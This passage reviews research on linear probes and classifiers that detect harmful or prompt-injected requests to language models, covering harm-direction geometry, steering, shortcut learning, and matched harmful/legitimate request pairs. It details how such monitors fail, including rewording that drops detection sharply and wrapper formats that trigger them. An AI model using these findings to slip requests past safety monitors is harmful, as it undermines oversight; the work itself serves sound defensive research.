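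*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) gives a clear example of the format problem in prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A direction fitted on one style of attack in Qwen3-8B detected an unseen style with 96% accuracy. But when the researchers put a harmless instruction into the same wrapper text, the direction flagged it 98% of the time, almost as often as a malicious one, so it had mostly learned to detect injected instructions, whether harmful or not.

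The activations also contained some information about harm. With the wrapper held fixed and the test goals kept out of training, malicious and harmless goals still separated with a mean score of 0.97 over layers 20 to 32. The score fell to 0.89 when the harmless goals also involved actions with outside effects. A held-out test therefore needs harmless prompts in the same format as the held-out harmful ones.

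Tsatsos comes close to such a test for a linear harm probe. The XSTest prompts form eight groups, each with safe prompts and unsafe contrasts that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos trains each probe and chooses its layer using only seven groups, then tests it on the eighth. The probes reach AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so they have learned something that carries over to new alarming words.

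However, the groups divide safe prompts by what makes them sound unsafe, such as homonyms, figurative language or historical events, not by category of harm. Violence can appear in several groups, so a probe tested on one group may have been trained on the same kind of harm in another.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) holds out kinds of harm, but it tests a dedicated safety classifier rather than a linear probe on another model's activations. The researchers removed all prompts on certain risk topics from the WildGuardMix training data and checked whether the classifier still labelled prompts on those topics as unsafe. The only notable drop was for copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. Copyright may resemble C, since a request to copy a book has little in common with a request for a weapon.

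Accuracy here is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flagged. A classifier that flagged everything unfamiliar would also score well, so the classifier must be tested on matching harmless prompts on the same topics before the result can be evidence that it detects a general concept of harm.

A third study, *Geometry-Lite* (2026), held out whole benchmarks, training probes for nine models on six benchmarks and testing them on a seventh. Probes that combined several layers had a pooled AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.842 for the best single-layer probe. When both used several layers, the mean difference did as well as trained linear boundaries on the held-out benchmark, although the trained boundaries did better when training and test prompts came from the same benchmarks.

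The results varied a lot between benchmarks. On ToxicChat, the mean difference over several layers reached 0.877 and the best single layer 0.751, while on BeaverTails all five methods scored between 0.733 and 0.767. Holding out a benchmark changes the wording, the mix of harms and often the definition of the label all at once, so a drop in AUROC can't be attributed to an unfamiliar kind of harm.

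### Removing the general component

Even a clean success on a held-out category would not show which shared component the probe uses. Projecting out the general component, g, can help to settle this. Researchers can keep the probe and remove g from its weights, and the drop in a category's score then measures how much of that score came through g. They can also remove g from the activations and fit a new probe, which shows whether the other components are enough for detection.

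In the worked example, a new probe fitted on A and B after the removal points along a + b. It scores A at 1.41, so it can still detect A, but it scores C at zero. Similarly, if a probe relies on the hierarchy for unfamiliar harms, removing the general component should reduce detection of a held-out category much more than detection of the categories in the training data.

Llorente-Saguer removed the refusal direction, rather than a general harm direction, and tested probes with and without refitting. With maximum pooling, AUROC hardly changed for the refitted probes and fell by at most 0.004 for the original ones, so the original probes' scores barely depended on the refusal direction. Taking both measurements for a general harm direction, and repeating them on held-out categories, would test whether probes depend on the hierarchy.

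Researchers don't know g, so they have to estimate it. The average of A and B, 3g + a + b, also contains a and b. Projecting this average out moves A to a − b and B to b − a, on opposite sides of the harmless average. Any linear probe that scores A above the harmless average must then score B below it. The probe can no longer detect both pooled categories, even though a and b alone would have been enough to do so. This problem also affected Llorente-Saguer's refitted harm probes.

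Estimating g from other categories avoids this if there are enough of them. Suppose each category is the sum of 3g and a specific part of length 2, with the specific parts orthogonal to g and to each other. The average of ten categories then lies 12° from g, and the average of two lies 25° from it. The estimate should also leave out the tested category, which would otherwise share a component with the average by construction.

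None of these studies holds out a category of harm and also removes a general direction estimated from the others, so none isolates a linear probe's reliance on the hierarchy. The 1,100 matched pairs that Park and colleagues built for the 11 CatQA categories would be enough for a first attempt. Researchers could train a probe on ten categories, test it on the eleventh against that category's harmless prompts, and repeat this with the general direction removed. They could then compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing a direction that separates two harmless topics.

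### Parent and child probes

Another approach is to compare a probe for harm in general (the parent) with a probe for one category (the child). In the worked example, the child probe, fitted on A alone, scores A at 3.61, B at 2.50 and C at 0.83. The parent probe, fitted on A and B, scores them at 3.32, 3.32 and 0.90. The child therefore scores its own category slightly higher than the parent does, and the sibling category clearly lower. This is expected if A and B share a component and each also has a specific one. The child would score B at zero if there were no shared component, and the probes for A and B would be identical if there were no specific ones.

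Accuracy may be too coarse to show these differences, since both probes would probably detect nearly all of A. The similarity between their directions can also be misleading unless the parent's training data exclude the child's prompts.

Zhao and colleagues found that the harm directions for different categories were further apart in newer models such as Qwen2 and Llama 3, and they suggest that more capable models may distinguish kinds of harm more finely. If so, a probe trained on a few categories might transfer less well to other categories in those models.

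Any such comparison depends on which harmless prompts are used. Suppose A is tax fraud and the component a mostly represents the topic of tax, so that ordinary tax questions lie at 1.5a. Relative to general harmless prompts, tax fraud has a specific component of 2a. Relative to tax questions, it lies at 3g + 0.5a, so most of the specific component is the topic. Each category therefore needs its own harmless prompts, to remove the topic as well as the shared baseline.

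Harmful and harmless requests often can't be matched perfectly. One of Park and colleagues' pairs contrasts a request for a virus that deletes files with one for a tool that backs files up. The two requests have the same sentence form but differ in topic. The pair for adult content contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, and the topic puts the first request in the category. A direction fitted on such pairs may partly encode topic, and may do so more in some categories than in others.

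*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses separate pairs to find a direction for each of two broader risks, harmful content and unsafe tool use by an AI agent. In both a Qwen and a Llama model, the cosine between the two directions stayed near zero through most layers. Noisy estimates would also produce a low cosine, but they are an unlikely explanation here. When the study tested how stable the directions were, the similarity reached 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, about 50 times what random directions would give.

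In the worked example, even A and C, which share only a little of g, have a cosine of 0.26. The near-zero result suggests that a probe for harmful content would not detect unsafe tool use. But these two risks differ much more than fraud and malware do, so different kinds of harmful content could still share a component.

### Steering with what is left of a category

Park and colleagues removed the general component from a category's harm direction and tested how the remainder affects the model's own computation. If the model used only the general component to identify harm, adding the remainder to its activations should not make it identify a harmless request as harmful.

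They used the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each category, they took the matched pairs, 20 from each subcategory, and subtracted the mean activation of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones. The activations came from the last token of the user's request, and the calculation was repeated at every layer. Another 100 pairs, drawn about evenly from all categories, gave the general harm vector. If v is a category's vector and u is the general vector scaled to length one, the category residual is

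r = v − (v·u)u

This is projecting out, applied to a direction instead of an activation. The residual is orthogonal to the general vector by construction, so the orthogonality is not evidence of a hierarchy. A vector for an unrelated concept, such as gardening, would also leave an orthogonal residual.

The theory of hierarchical concepts requires v·u, the length of the part that the formula removes, to be the same for every category. If the general vector is the average of the category vectors, these lengths average to the general vector's length whether or not the theory is true, so the test is how much they differ between categories.

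In the main experiment, Park and colleagues asked each model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, adapting a task from Zhao and colleagues. The correct answer was "No". They then added a category residual at the tokens of the instruction, at every layer, and counted how often the answer changed to "Certainly". At each layer, every residual's length was the same fraction of the general vector's length (0.25 in Gemma and Llama, 0.6 in Qwen).

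The residuals for hate, harassment and violence and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller ones. The other five, including fraud and malware, had little or no effect. In a second experiment, the researchers added the residuals while the models answered harmless instructions and counted refusals. The table shows how well the rankings of the 11 categories agreed between models, as Spearman correlations, where 1 means the same order:

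| Effect of the residual | Gemma and Llama | Gemma and Qwen | Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a harmless instruction harmful | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Refusing a harmless instruction | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The ranking for refusal varied more between models. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. Within each model, residuals that raised judged harm more also tended to cause more refusals, with correlations of 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. In Qwen, however, the hate residual raised harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless instructions, while the illegal-activity residual raised harmful judgements by 5.1 points and made it refuse 7.1%.

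Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals carry harmfulness beyond the meaning of the category. The differences between categories partly support this, since a push of the same length had a large effect for some residuals and almost none for others. Length alone therefore can't explain the result.

But a residual can still contain some of the true general component. In the worked example, the average of A, B and C points along 7g + 2a + 2b + 3c rather than g. Projecting out this average leaves 0.35g in A's residual and −0.70g in C's, even though both residuals are exactly orthogonal to the average. If a model's harmfulness rating depended only on g, steering with A's residual would therefore raise its rating of a harmless request, and steering with C's would lower it.

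If the general vector is the average of the category vectors, the residuals add up to zero before they are scaled to equal length. In a model whose harm judgement is linear, decreases from some residuals must therefore balance increases from others. The experiment could hardly have detected the decreases, because the unsteered models were already expected to answer "No". It would therefore show large effects for some categories and almost none for others. Steering harmful requests with the residuals that had no effect would help test this explanation. If those residuals contain a negative general component, they should make harmful requests seem less harmful.

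The agreement between models does not rule this out either, because all three were tested with the same taxonomy and the same kind of matched pairs. They could share an order that depends on how strongly the pairs in each category differ. Adult content had a larger effect than child abuse, so the order does not simply follow severity as most people would see it.

### From specific harm to general harm

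Park and colleagues also tested how the residuals affect later layers. They added a residual to the activation at the last token of a harmless request, one layer at a time, scaled to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 times the activation's length. At every later layer, they measured the change in the cosine between the activation and that layer's general harm vector. For comparison, they repeated this with five random directions orthogonal to the general vector.

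Most residuals raised the later cosines more than the random directions did, and stronger steering increased the effect. Adding the residual in the middle or later layers usually had the largest effect. This result and the two steering results also held on a second set of 100 harmless prompts.

One would expect this if the model first represented a specific kind of harm and then computed general harm from it. A probe at a late layer might then read the general component even though the model had derived it from a specific one. Projecting out the general component at a single layer may also fail to remove it from the model's computation, because later layers can recompute it.

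However, the random directions are a weak control, because most of them don't correspond to anything the model represents, whereas the residuals come from real differences between prompts. Adding a vector of the same size that separates two harmless topics, such as gardening and tax, would show whether any meaningful direction moves later activations towards general harm. The leftover general component described above could also contribute to the effect, because later layers might amplify it.

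Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found more direct evidence that a model uses some of the same weights to produce different kinds of harmful responses. When they removed a small set of weights that matter for producing one kind, other kinds also became much less common. They had excluded prompts that belonged to both the category used to find the weights and the category being tested, so overlapping examples don't explain the result. For malware and privacy violation, for example, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data.

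The weights for different harms overlapped substantially with one another but hardly at all with those for a trivia task. Models without the harm weights could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, so recognition seems to rely on something other than the shared mechanism that produces harmful answers. A probe that reads the request might therefore work equally well on a model that had lost this mechanism.

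## Wording, format and dataset differences as shortcuts

Fitting a harm probe gives weight to any feature that separates the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. If the harmful prompts are also longer, or mostly questions, or end in different punctuation, you can't tell from the labels alone which difference matters. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data only because of how the prompts were collected.

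Suppose activations have one coordinate for sentence form and one for harm. The harmless training prompts lie at (0, 0), and the harmful ones, which all share an unusual form, lie at (3, 2). The probe's weights are the difference between the group means, (3, 2), divided by its length, √13. The threshold is 1.80, halfway between the two groups' scores.

| Prompt | Form | Harm | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
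| Harmless, ordinary form | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Harmful, unusual form | 3 | 2 | 3.61 | yes |
| Harmless, unusual form | 3 | 0 | 2.50 | yes |
| Harmful, ordinary form | 0 | 2 | 1.11 | no |

The probe correctly classifies both kinds of prompt in its training data (the first two rows) but misclassifies the other two kinds. More prompts from the same two sources would not help, because form and harm would still be correlated.

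If the scores in each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold catches only 4% of the harmful prompts in ordinary form. As a group, these harmful prompts still usually rank above harmless prompts in ordinary form (AUROC 0.975), but they almost always rank below harmless prompts in the unusual form (AUROC below 0.01). A low detection rate at a fixed threshold can therefore mean either that the scores have shifted or that the ranking has failed.

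### From 98% to near zero

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that harm probes depend mainly on shortcuts. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, on the last token's activation from the last layer. They did this for seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

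They then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful set, either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three unseen sets. Dolly contains harmless instructions, so its column shows the probes' false alarms.

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly flagged | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
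| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTails | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTails | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Wang and colleagues report only accuracy at a fixed threshold, but comparing the columns shows something about how the probes rank harmful and harmless prompts. Nine of their 14 probes flagged a smaller share of the harmful HarmBench prompts than of the harmless Dolly prompts. For the probe in the last row, every HarmBench prompt scored below the top tenth of Dolly prompts, so any threshold low enough to catch any of them would also flag at least a tenth of Dolly. The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTails still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones to some extent, since it flagged AdvBench prompts three times as often as Dolly prompts.

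Classifiers based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on test prompts from the training datasets. Wang and colleagues report that naive Bayes classifiers, which estimated the class from counts of words and short word sequences, were 84% to 100% accurate on these prompts, and mostly above 95%. They don't report these classifiers' accuracy on other datasets. Words were enough to predict the labels in the training datasets, but this doesn't show that the probes relied on the same words.

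Probes on the first layer, where the model has hardly processed the text, were also 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data. At that depth, the last token's activation contains little information about the rest of the prompt, so the probes may have partly detected how the prompts end, as with the full stops in AdvBench.

### Swapping the content and rewording it

To test the effect of form directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content in the same grammatical structure, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe still flagged 79.4% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmful (an accuracy of 20.6%). Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts.

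GPT-4o then reworded the swapped AdvBench and HarmBench prompts without changing their new, harmless meaning. The probes flagged 64% to 79% of these prompts before the rewording and 0% to 17% afterwards. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend heavily on "instructional patterns", meaning the typical phrasing of harmful requests. They also found that the probes respond to alarming words, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

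The swap is good evidence that form alone can push a prompt over the threshold. It does not show that the probes ignored content, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the scores of the two versions. In the toy example, the probe flags both the harmful prompt (3.61) and its harmless counterpart (2.50), but scores the harmful one higher in 97.5% of pairs. Some swaps may also have produced odd text, since GPT-4o was told to use words that sound or look similar, such as "book" for "bomb".

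The rewording result is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues report no matching test with reworded harmful prompts. If GPT-4o's style resembles the harmless training prompts, rewording might lower the scores of harmful requests just as much. The OLMo study described earlier reworded its test prompts, and the finished model's harm directions still scored high on them.

### What the probes learned and what the activations contain

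Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, so form and harm went together throughout the training data. Their results show that probes learn superficial patterns from such data, but not that probes would do so if form and harm varied separately. The experiments therefore don't establish their claim that learning such patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm".

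Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful prompts and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones, which suggests that they do have the relevant information. These answers required no training on the datasets, so they could not depend on shortcuts learned from that data. However, Wang and colleagues do not report the models' answers for the swapped prompts.

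More varied training data helps. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text, and trained each probe on all but one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench when that dataset was left out of training, compared with 15.2% and 41.7% for Wang and colleagues' two probes on the same model. But it caught only 42.8% of HarmBench.

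*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports how well probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in a similar set-up. Against a shared pool of harmless prompts, the AUROC was 0.98 for AdvBench and 0.81 for HarmBench. At a 1% false positive rate, the probes caught 78% of AdvBench prompts and 24% of HarmBench prompts. The ranking therefore transferred well to AdvBench but only partly to HarmBench, and a better threshold would not close that gap.

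Fomin also tested whether activations can identify which dataset a prompt came from. A linear classifier picked the right dataset out of 17 from raw activations 89% of the time. Six of the datasets were entirely harmful and five entirely harmless, so recognising any of these 11 is enough to know the label. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests on new prompts from the same datasets, gave an AUROC of 0.996 in Llama-3.1-8B. Testing on whole datasets left out of training lowered this to 0.912, and the same test gave 0.829 in the smallest of four models. Part of the drop may come from shifts in scores between probes, because the held-out AUROC pools scores from probes trained on different data.

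Fomin tried to remove the dataset information by projecting out the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, then trained new probes. Overall accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions hardly changed it. Detection fell by 34 points on one set of injection attacks and rose by 21 on another. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that separate harmful from harmless prompts.

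### Comparing probes with text-only baselines

A text-only baseline shows how much of a probe's performance the wording could explain. The usual baseline is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts scaled down for words that occur in many prompts. The regression learns one weight per word.

Tsatsos made this comparison for four base models. The best text-only classifier in the XSTest comparison described earlier used sequences of three to five characters. The probes beat it in every group for every model. Classifiers using single words or word pairs did worse, with an AUROC of 0.68, and one using only prompt length reached 0.51.

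Tsatsos then trained both kinds of classifier on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and "hard" prompts that only sound harmful. The character classifier reached 0.640.

| Base model | Probe's margin, XSTest | Probe's AUROC, OR-Bench | Probe's margin, OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Hard prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 67% | 29% |
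| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 81% | 29% |

The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so they did not treat everything unfamiliar as harmful. They responded to the appearance of harm, and at the default threshold they would block about a third of the OR-Bench requests that sound dangerous but are labelled harmless. Some of those requests may actually be harmful, because the labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation rather than an independent judgement.

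The choice of harmless prompts strongly affects how well the probes appear to work. When Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with Alpaca instead of the hard prompts, all four probes reached an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998.

Beating a TF-IDF baseline does not prove that a probe detects harm. A TF-IDF classifier trained on 450 prompts cannot relate "murder" to "kill" unless both words occur in those prompts. The language model learned such relations from its own training text, so a probe can detect alarming vocabulary that is absent from the baseline's training data. A stricter baseline would use sentence vectors from an unrelated language model.

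Other comparisons are less favourable to probes. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) held out each of eleven datasets in turn, fitted one mean-difference direction on the other ten, and tested it on the held-out set. Four of the datasets concern written regulations or professional advice, and seven concern safety. The probe and a TF-IDF classifier both averaged an AUROC of 0.728 across all eleven. On the seven safety datasets, the probe averaged 0.72 and TF-IDF 0.69, but the probe scored higher on only four of the seven.

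Sadhu and colleagues also swapped content in a test where detectors judged whether a described case broke a written rule. Deleting the rule or replacing it with another did not change the accuracy of the activation probes or the dedicated safety classifiers. The detectors apparently responded to cases that sounded like violations, regardless of what the rule permitted.

A text-only baseline can also rule out a dataset. *ObserverBench* (2026) built a test that contrasted unsafe assistance with harmless discussion of the same security topic, but rejected it because both a probe and TF-IDF solved it, even with one family of topics held out. More examples with the same vocabulary would not have fixed the test. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF did well on some safety benchmarks when distinctive keywords appeared in both training and test prompts. It did much worse when the test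 prompts left out those keywords or used the same vocabulary in both classes.

### Reusing a probe on a successor model

Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe fitted to a base model still works on models that developers later train from it. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but without refitting, the probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

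In the reasoning models, directions for 38 unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by amounts similar to the harm direction, so the rotation was not specific to harm. Much of the movement may be at right angles to the probe's weights, which would leave the probe's score unchanged.

The probes still relied on the appearance of harm after they were transferred to the reasoning models. There they flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. The AUROC values were similar and do not reflect this increase.

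### Training against shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to break the link between form and harm in the training data. In the toy example, this means adding equal numbers of harmless prompts at (3, 0) and harmful prompts at (0, 2). The harmful average is then (1.5, 2) and the harmless average is (1.5, 0). Their difference is (0, 2), so the probe gives no weight to form.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied shortcuts in prompt-injection probes in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Standard training data contrasts the moment when an agent has just read an attack with other moments in the same conversation. A classifier using only seven numbers describing position and text length, with no access to the model, reaches an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on that task. Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example: clean twins, which show the same moment without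 the attack, and look-alikes, which put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting.

Adding both clean twins and look-alikes to the training data reduced false alarms across six models, in applications that the probes had seen in training. The false alarm rate fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on clean twins and from 92–98% to 3–16% on look-alikes. Each addition mostly removed the shortcut it matched. With only clean twins added, the median probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes, and with only look-alikes added, it still flagged 37% of clean twins.

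Matched examples seem to mainly remove the shortcuts somebody has thought of. The improved probes still flagged a median of 33% of harmless instructions to human readers, which were not in the training data. Adding the examples also reduced detection in new applications, where the median probe caught 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 89% for the same classifier without them. The approach should carry over to harm probes, but Kale and Vishwanath did not test that.

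*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) changes the training objective instead. It starts from the streamed probe of Cunningham and colleagues, which can raise a false alarm when a harmless scientific conversation contains a few alarming terms. That probe gives most weight to the highest-scoring window of 16 tokens. The new objective averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so that no single window determines the result. It also penalizes variance in the window scores of harmless conversations, which discourages isolated peaks.

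On one set of biological-weapons attacks, AUROC rose from 0.974 to about 0.982, and TPR at 1% FPR rose by about 36% relative to the earlier probe. The chemical-weapons results use a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. In Llama-3.1-8B, this score rose from 78.9 to 81.0 with the eight-window average, and to 81.7 when the penalty was added. Repeated runs of the new method had a standard deviation of about 2.6, so this gain is uncertain, although Qwen3 and Gemma 2 also improved.

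Averaging the top eight windows gives limited protection against a single alarming word, because a new window starts at every token, so the word falls into 16 overlapping windows and can raise all of the top eight. The variance penalty probably matters more for isolated words. Neither change helps when the shortcut appears throughout the text, and He and colleagues report that long expert discussions full of technical terms still cause false alarms.

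David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's request and read the activation at the end of that instruction. They trained and tested the probes with the same instruction. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with HarmBench as the unseen dataset.

| Added instruction | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 24% |
| Read the message carefully | 0.88 | 21% |
| Classify the input as A or B | 0.90 | 5% |
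| Classify the input as malicious or benign | 0.91 | 45% |

Asking the model to choose between two meaningless labels improved the ranking almost as much as asking it about malice, but only the malice question improved detection at a strict threshold. The malice question raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen across nine datasets. David and Fomin do not claim that the resulting probe detects harmfulness itself.

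The text that follows a request also affects how parallel the directions for different attacks look. In Gemma-4-12B, directions fitted to different sources of attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 without an instruction and 0.90 with a classification instruction.

General-purpose remedies have so far done little to improve accuracy on unseen datasets. Fomin tried seven, including reweighting the training examples and training the representation to remove information about which dataset an example came from. They changed accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

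### Controls for a harm probe

Four controls would catch most of these shortcuts, but each has a blind spot.

| Control | Sign of a shortcut | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline on the same test prompts | The baseline ranks them about as well as the probe | Alarming vocabulary that only a language model can recognise |
| Same probe on an untrained copy of the model | AUROC is already high | Cues such as tone that only a trained model represents |
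| Whole datasets left out of training | AUROC falls sharply | Cues that the datasets share |
| Harmful content swapped for harmless content in the same form | The swapped prompt scores about as high as the original | Differences in topic between the two versions |

Comparison with an untrained model matters because the OLMo study found that AUROC can be very high before training begins. For unseen datasets, researchers should report both AUROC and detection at a fixed threshold, and include harmless prompts that sound alarming. In a content swap, they should compare scores within each pair and reword both versions.

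Wang and colleagues used every control except the untrained model, and Tsatsos used the text-only baseline and an unseen dataset. Even a probe that passed all four controls might detect dangerous topics rather than harmful requests, because replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request changes its topic as well as its harmfulness.

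## Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

To rule out the possibility that a probe is detecting topic instead of harmfulness, researchers need pairs of requests that share a topic and differ only in whether they are harmful. Such pairs are harder to write than pairs that share only their wording. For example, one request might ask for help analysing a malware sample during an authorised incident response, and another for help deploying it on a company's network. Both use the same vocabulary and require much the same technical knowledge. They differ in what the user wants to do and whether they have permission, which may take only a few words to express.

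A probe that detects the malware branch of a harm taxonomy would flag both requests. In the earlier notation, a harmful malware request lies at 3g + 2m, where g is harm in general and m is malware. The analyst's request should lie near 2m, so a probe can separate the two by measuring along g but not along m. But if g is estimated by comparing harmful requests with everyday prompts, the estimate may also include whatever dangerous subjects have in common, which the analyst's request contains too.

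### 450 matched pairs

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 450 matched pairs of requests. In each pair, one request asks for something that would materially help to cause harm. The other is similar in form but asks for legitimate work on the same topic, such as research, moderation or authorised defence.

The labels depend only on the text of the request, so permission counts only if the user states it. A request from a user who falsely claims to be authorised would therefore get the label "harmless". No classifier that reads only the text can check such a claim, so even a perfect result on these pairs would not show that a probe works when users lie.

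Schwarz rebuilt Llorente-Saguer's mean-difference probe in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using separate prompts to fit the direction, choose the layer and check the result. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on the broad contrast between harmful and everyday prompts. With a threshold also set on this broad data, the probe flagged 94% to 98% of 320 held-out AdvBench prompts.

On the main set of 70 matched pairs, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With the threshold unchanged, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of their harmless partners. The largest of the three other sets, with 217 pairs, shows how much this varies between models:

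| Model | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 99.5% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88% | 50% |

In the first three models, the probe flags almost any request on a dangerous subject. The two Qwen probes are somewhat better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same subject, but a filter that blocks half of all legitimate requests on these subjects would still be useless to a security analyst.

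### Ordering a pair versus setting a threshold

A probe can score the harmful request higher in every pair and still be unable to filter requests. Suppose activations have one coordinate for how dangerous the topic is and one for the requested action, which is 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if it is legitimate. In the broad training data, harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0). The mean-difference weights are then (3, 1), so the score is three times the topic coordinate plus the action coordinate. Here are four invented pairs:

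| Harmful request | Legitimate request | Topic coordinate | Harmful score | Legitimate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy malware on a company's network | Analyse malware for an authorised incident response | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| Copy a bank's email to collect passwords | Write a phishing test that an employer has ordered for its staff | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Open a neighbour's lock unnoticed | Open one's own lock after losing the key | 2 | 7 | 6 |
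| Claim a tax refund in a stranger's name | Claim a refund for a client who has signed an authorisation | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The harmful request scores one point higher in all four pairs, so the pair ranking accuracy is 100%. But the legitimate malware request scores higher than three of the four harmful requests. The harmful request scores higher in ten of the 16 possible comparisons between a harmful and a legitimate request, which gives an AUROC of 0.625. A threshold of 5, halfway between the two broad training groups, blocks three of the harmful requests and three of the legitimate ones. Every threshold misclassifies at least three of the eight requests.

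A filter classifies each request without a matched one to compare it with. Pair ranking shows that a probe detects some difference between the two requests in a pair, so AUROC and the error rates are needed to show whether that difference is large enough to be useful across topics.

The real probes show the same pattern in a weaker form. On the main set, they ranked 83% of pairs correctly in Llama, 89% in Mistral-7B and 93% in the other three models. Schwarz then replaced each harmful request's harmless partner with a random one from the same category. The share of correctly ranked pairs fell to between 71% and 88%, a clear drop in four models and a borderline one in Qwen2.5-32B. So part of a request's score depends on its particular subject, even within one category.

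A better threshold would help Qwen2.5-32B more than Llama. A threshold at the median score of the harmful requests catches half of them by definition. It also blocks 14 of the 70 harmless partners in Llama, but only two in Qwen2.5-32B. A threshold at the median score of the harmless partners blocks half of them, and it misses 17 harmful requests in Llama and four in Qwen2.5-32B. Much of the false blocking in Qwen2.5-32B therefore comes from a badly placed threshold. In Llama, the two groups' scores overlap so much that moving the threshold to block fewer harmless requests mostly means missing more harmful ones, and vice versa.

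### Other classifiers trained on the broad data

The failure might be due to the simplicity of the mean difference rule. Schwarz trained three other classifiers on the same activations and the same broad data: logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a small neural network. Two text-only baselines used TF-IDF features, one on words and one on characters.

The table gives results on the 70 main pairs. The middle columns use the threshold from the broad data. The last column uses thresholds refitted on four fifths of the pairs and tested on the rest. It shows the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless ones blocked, so guessing gives 50%.

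| Classifier | AUROC | Harmful caught | Partners blocked | Error with refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.799–0.893 | 43–67% | 1–7% | 16–30% |
| Support vector machine | 0.726–0.803 | 20–57% | 1–21% | 23–38% |
| Neural network | 0.778–0.876 | 29–53% | 0–6% | 18–36% |
| Words only | 0.535 | 73% | 66% | 50% |
| Characters only | 0.567 | 79% | 80% | 44% |

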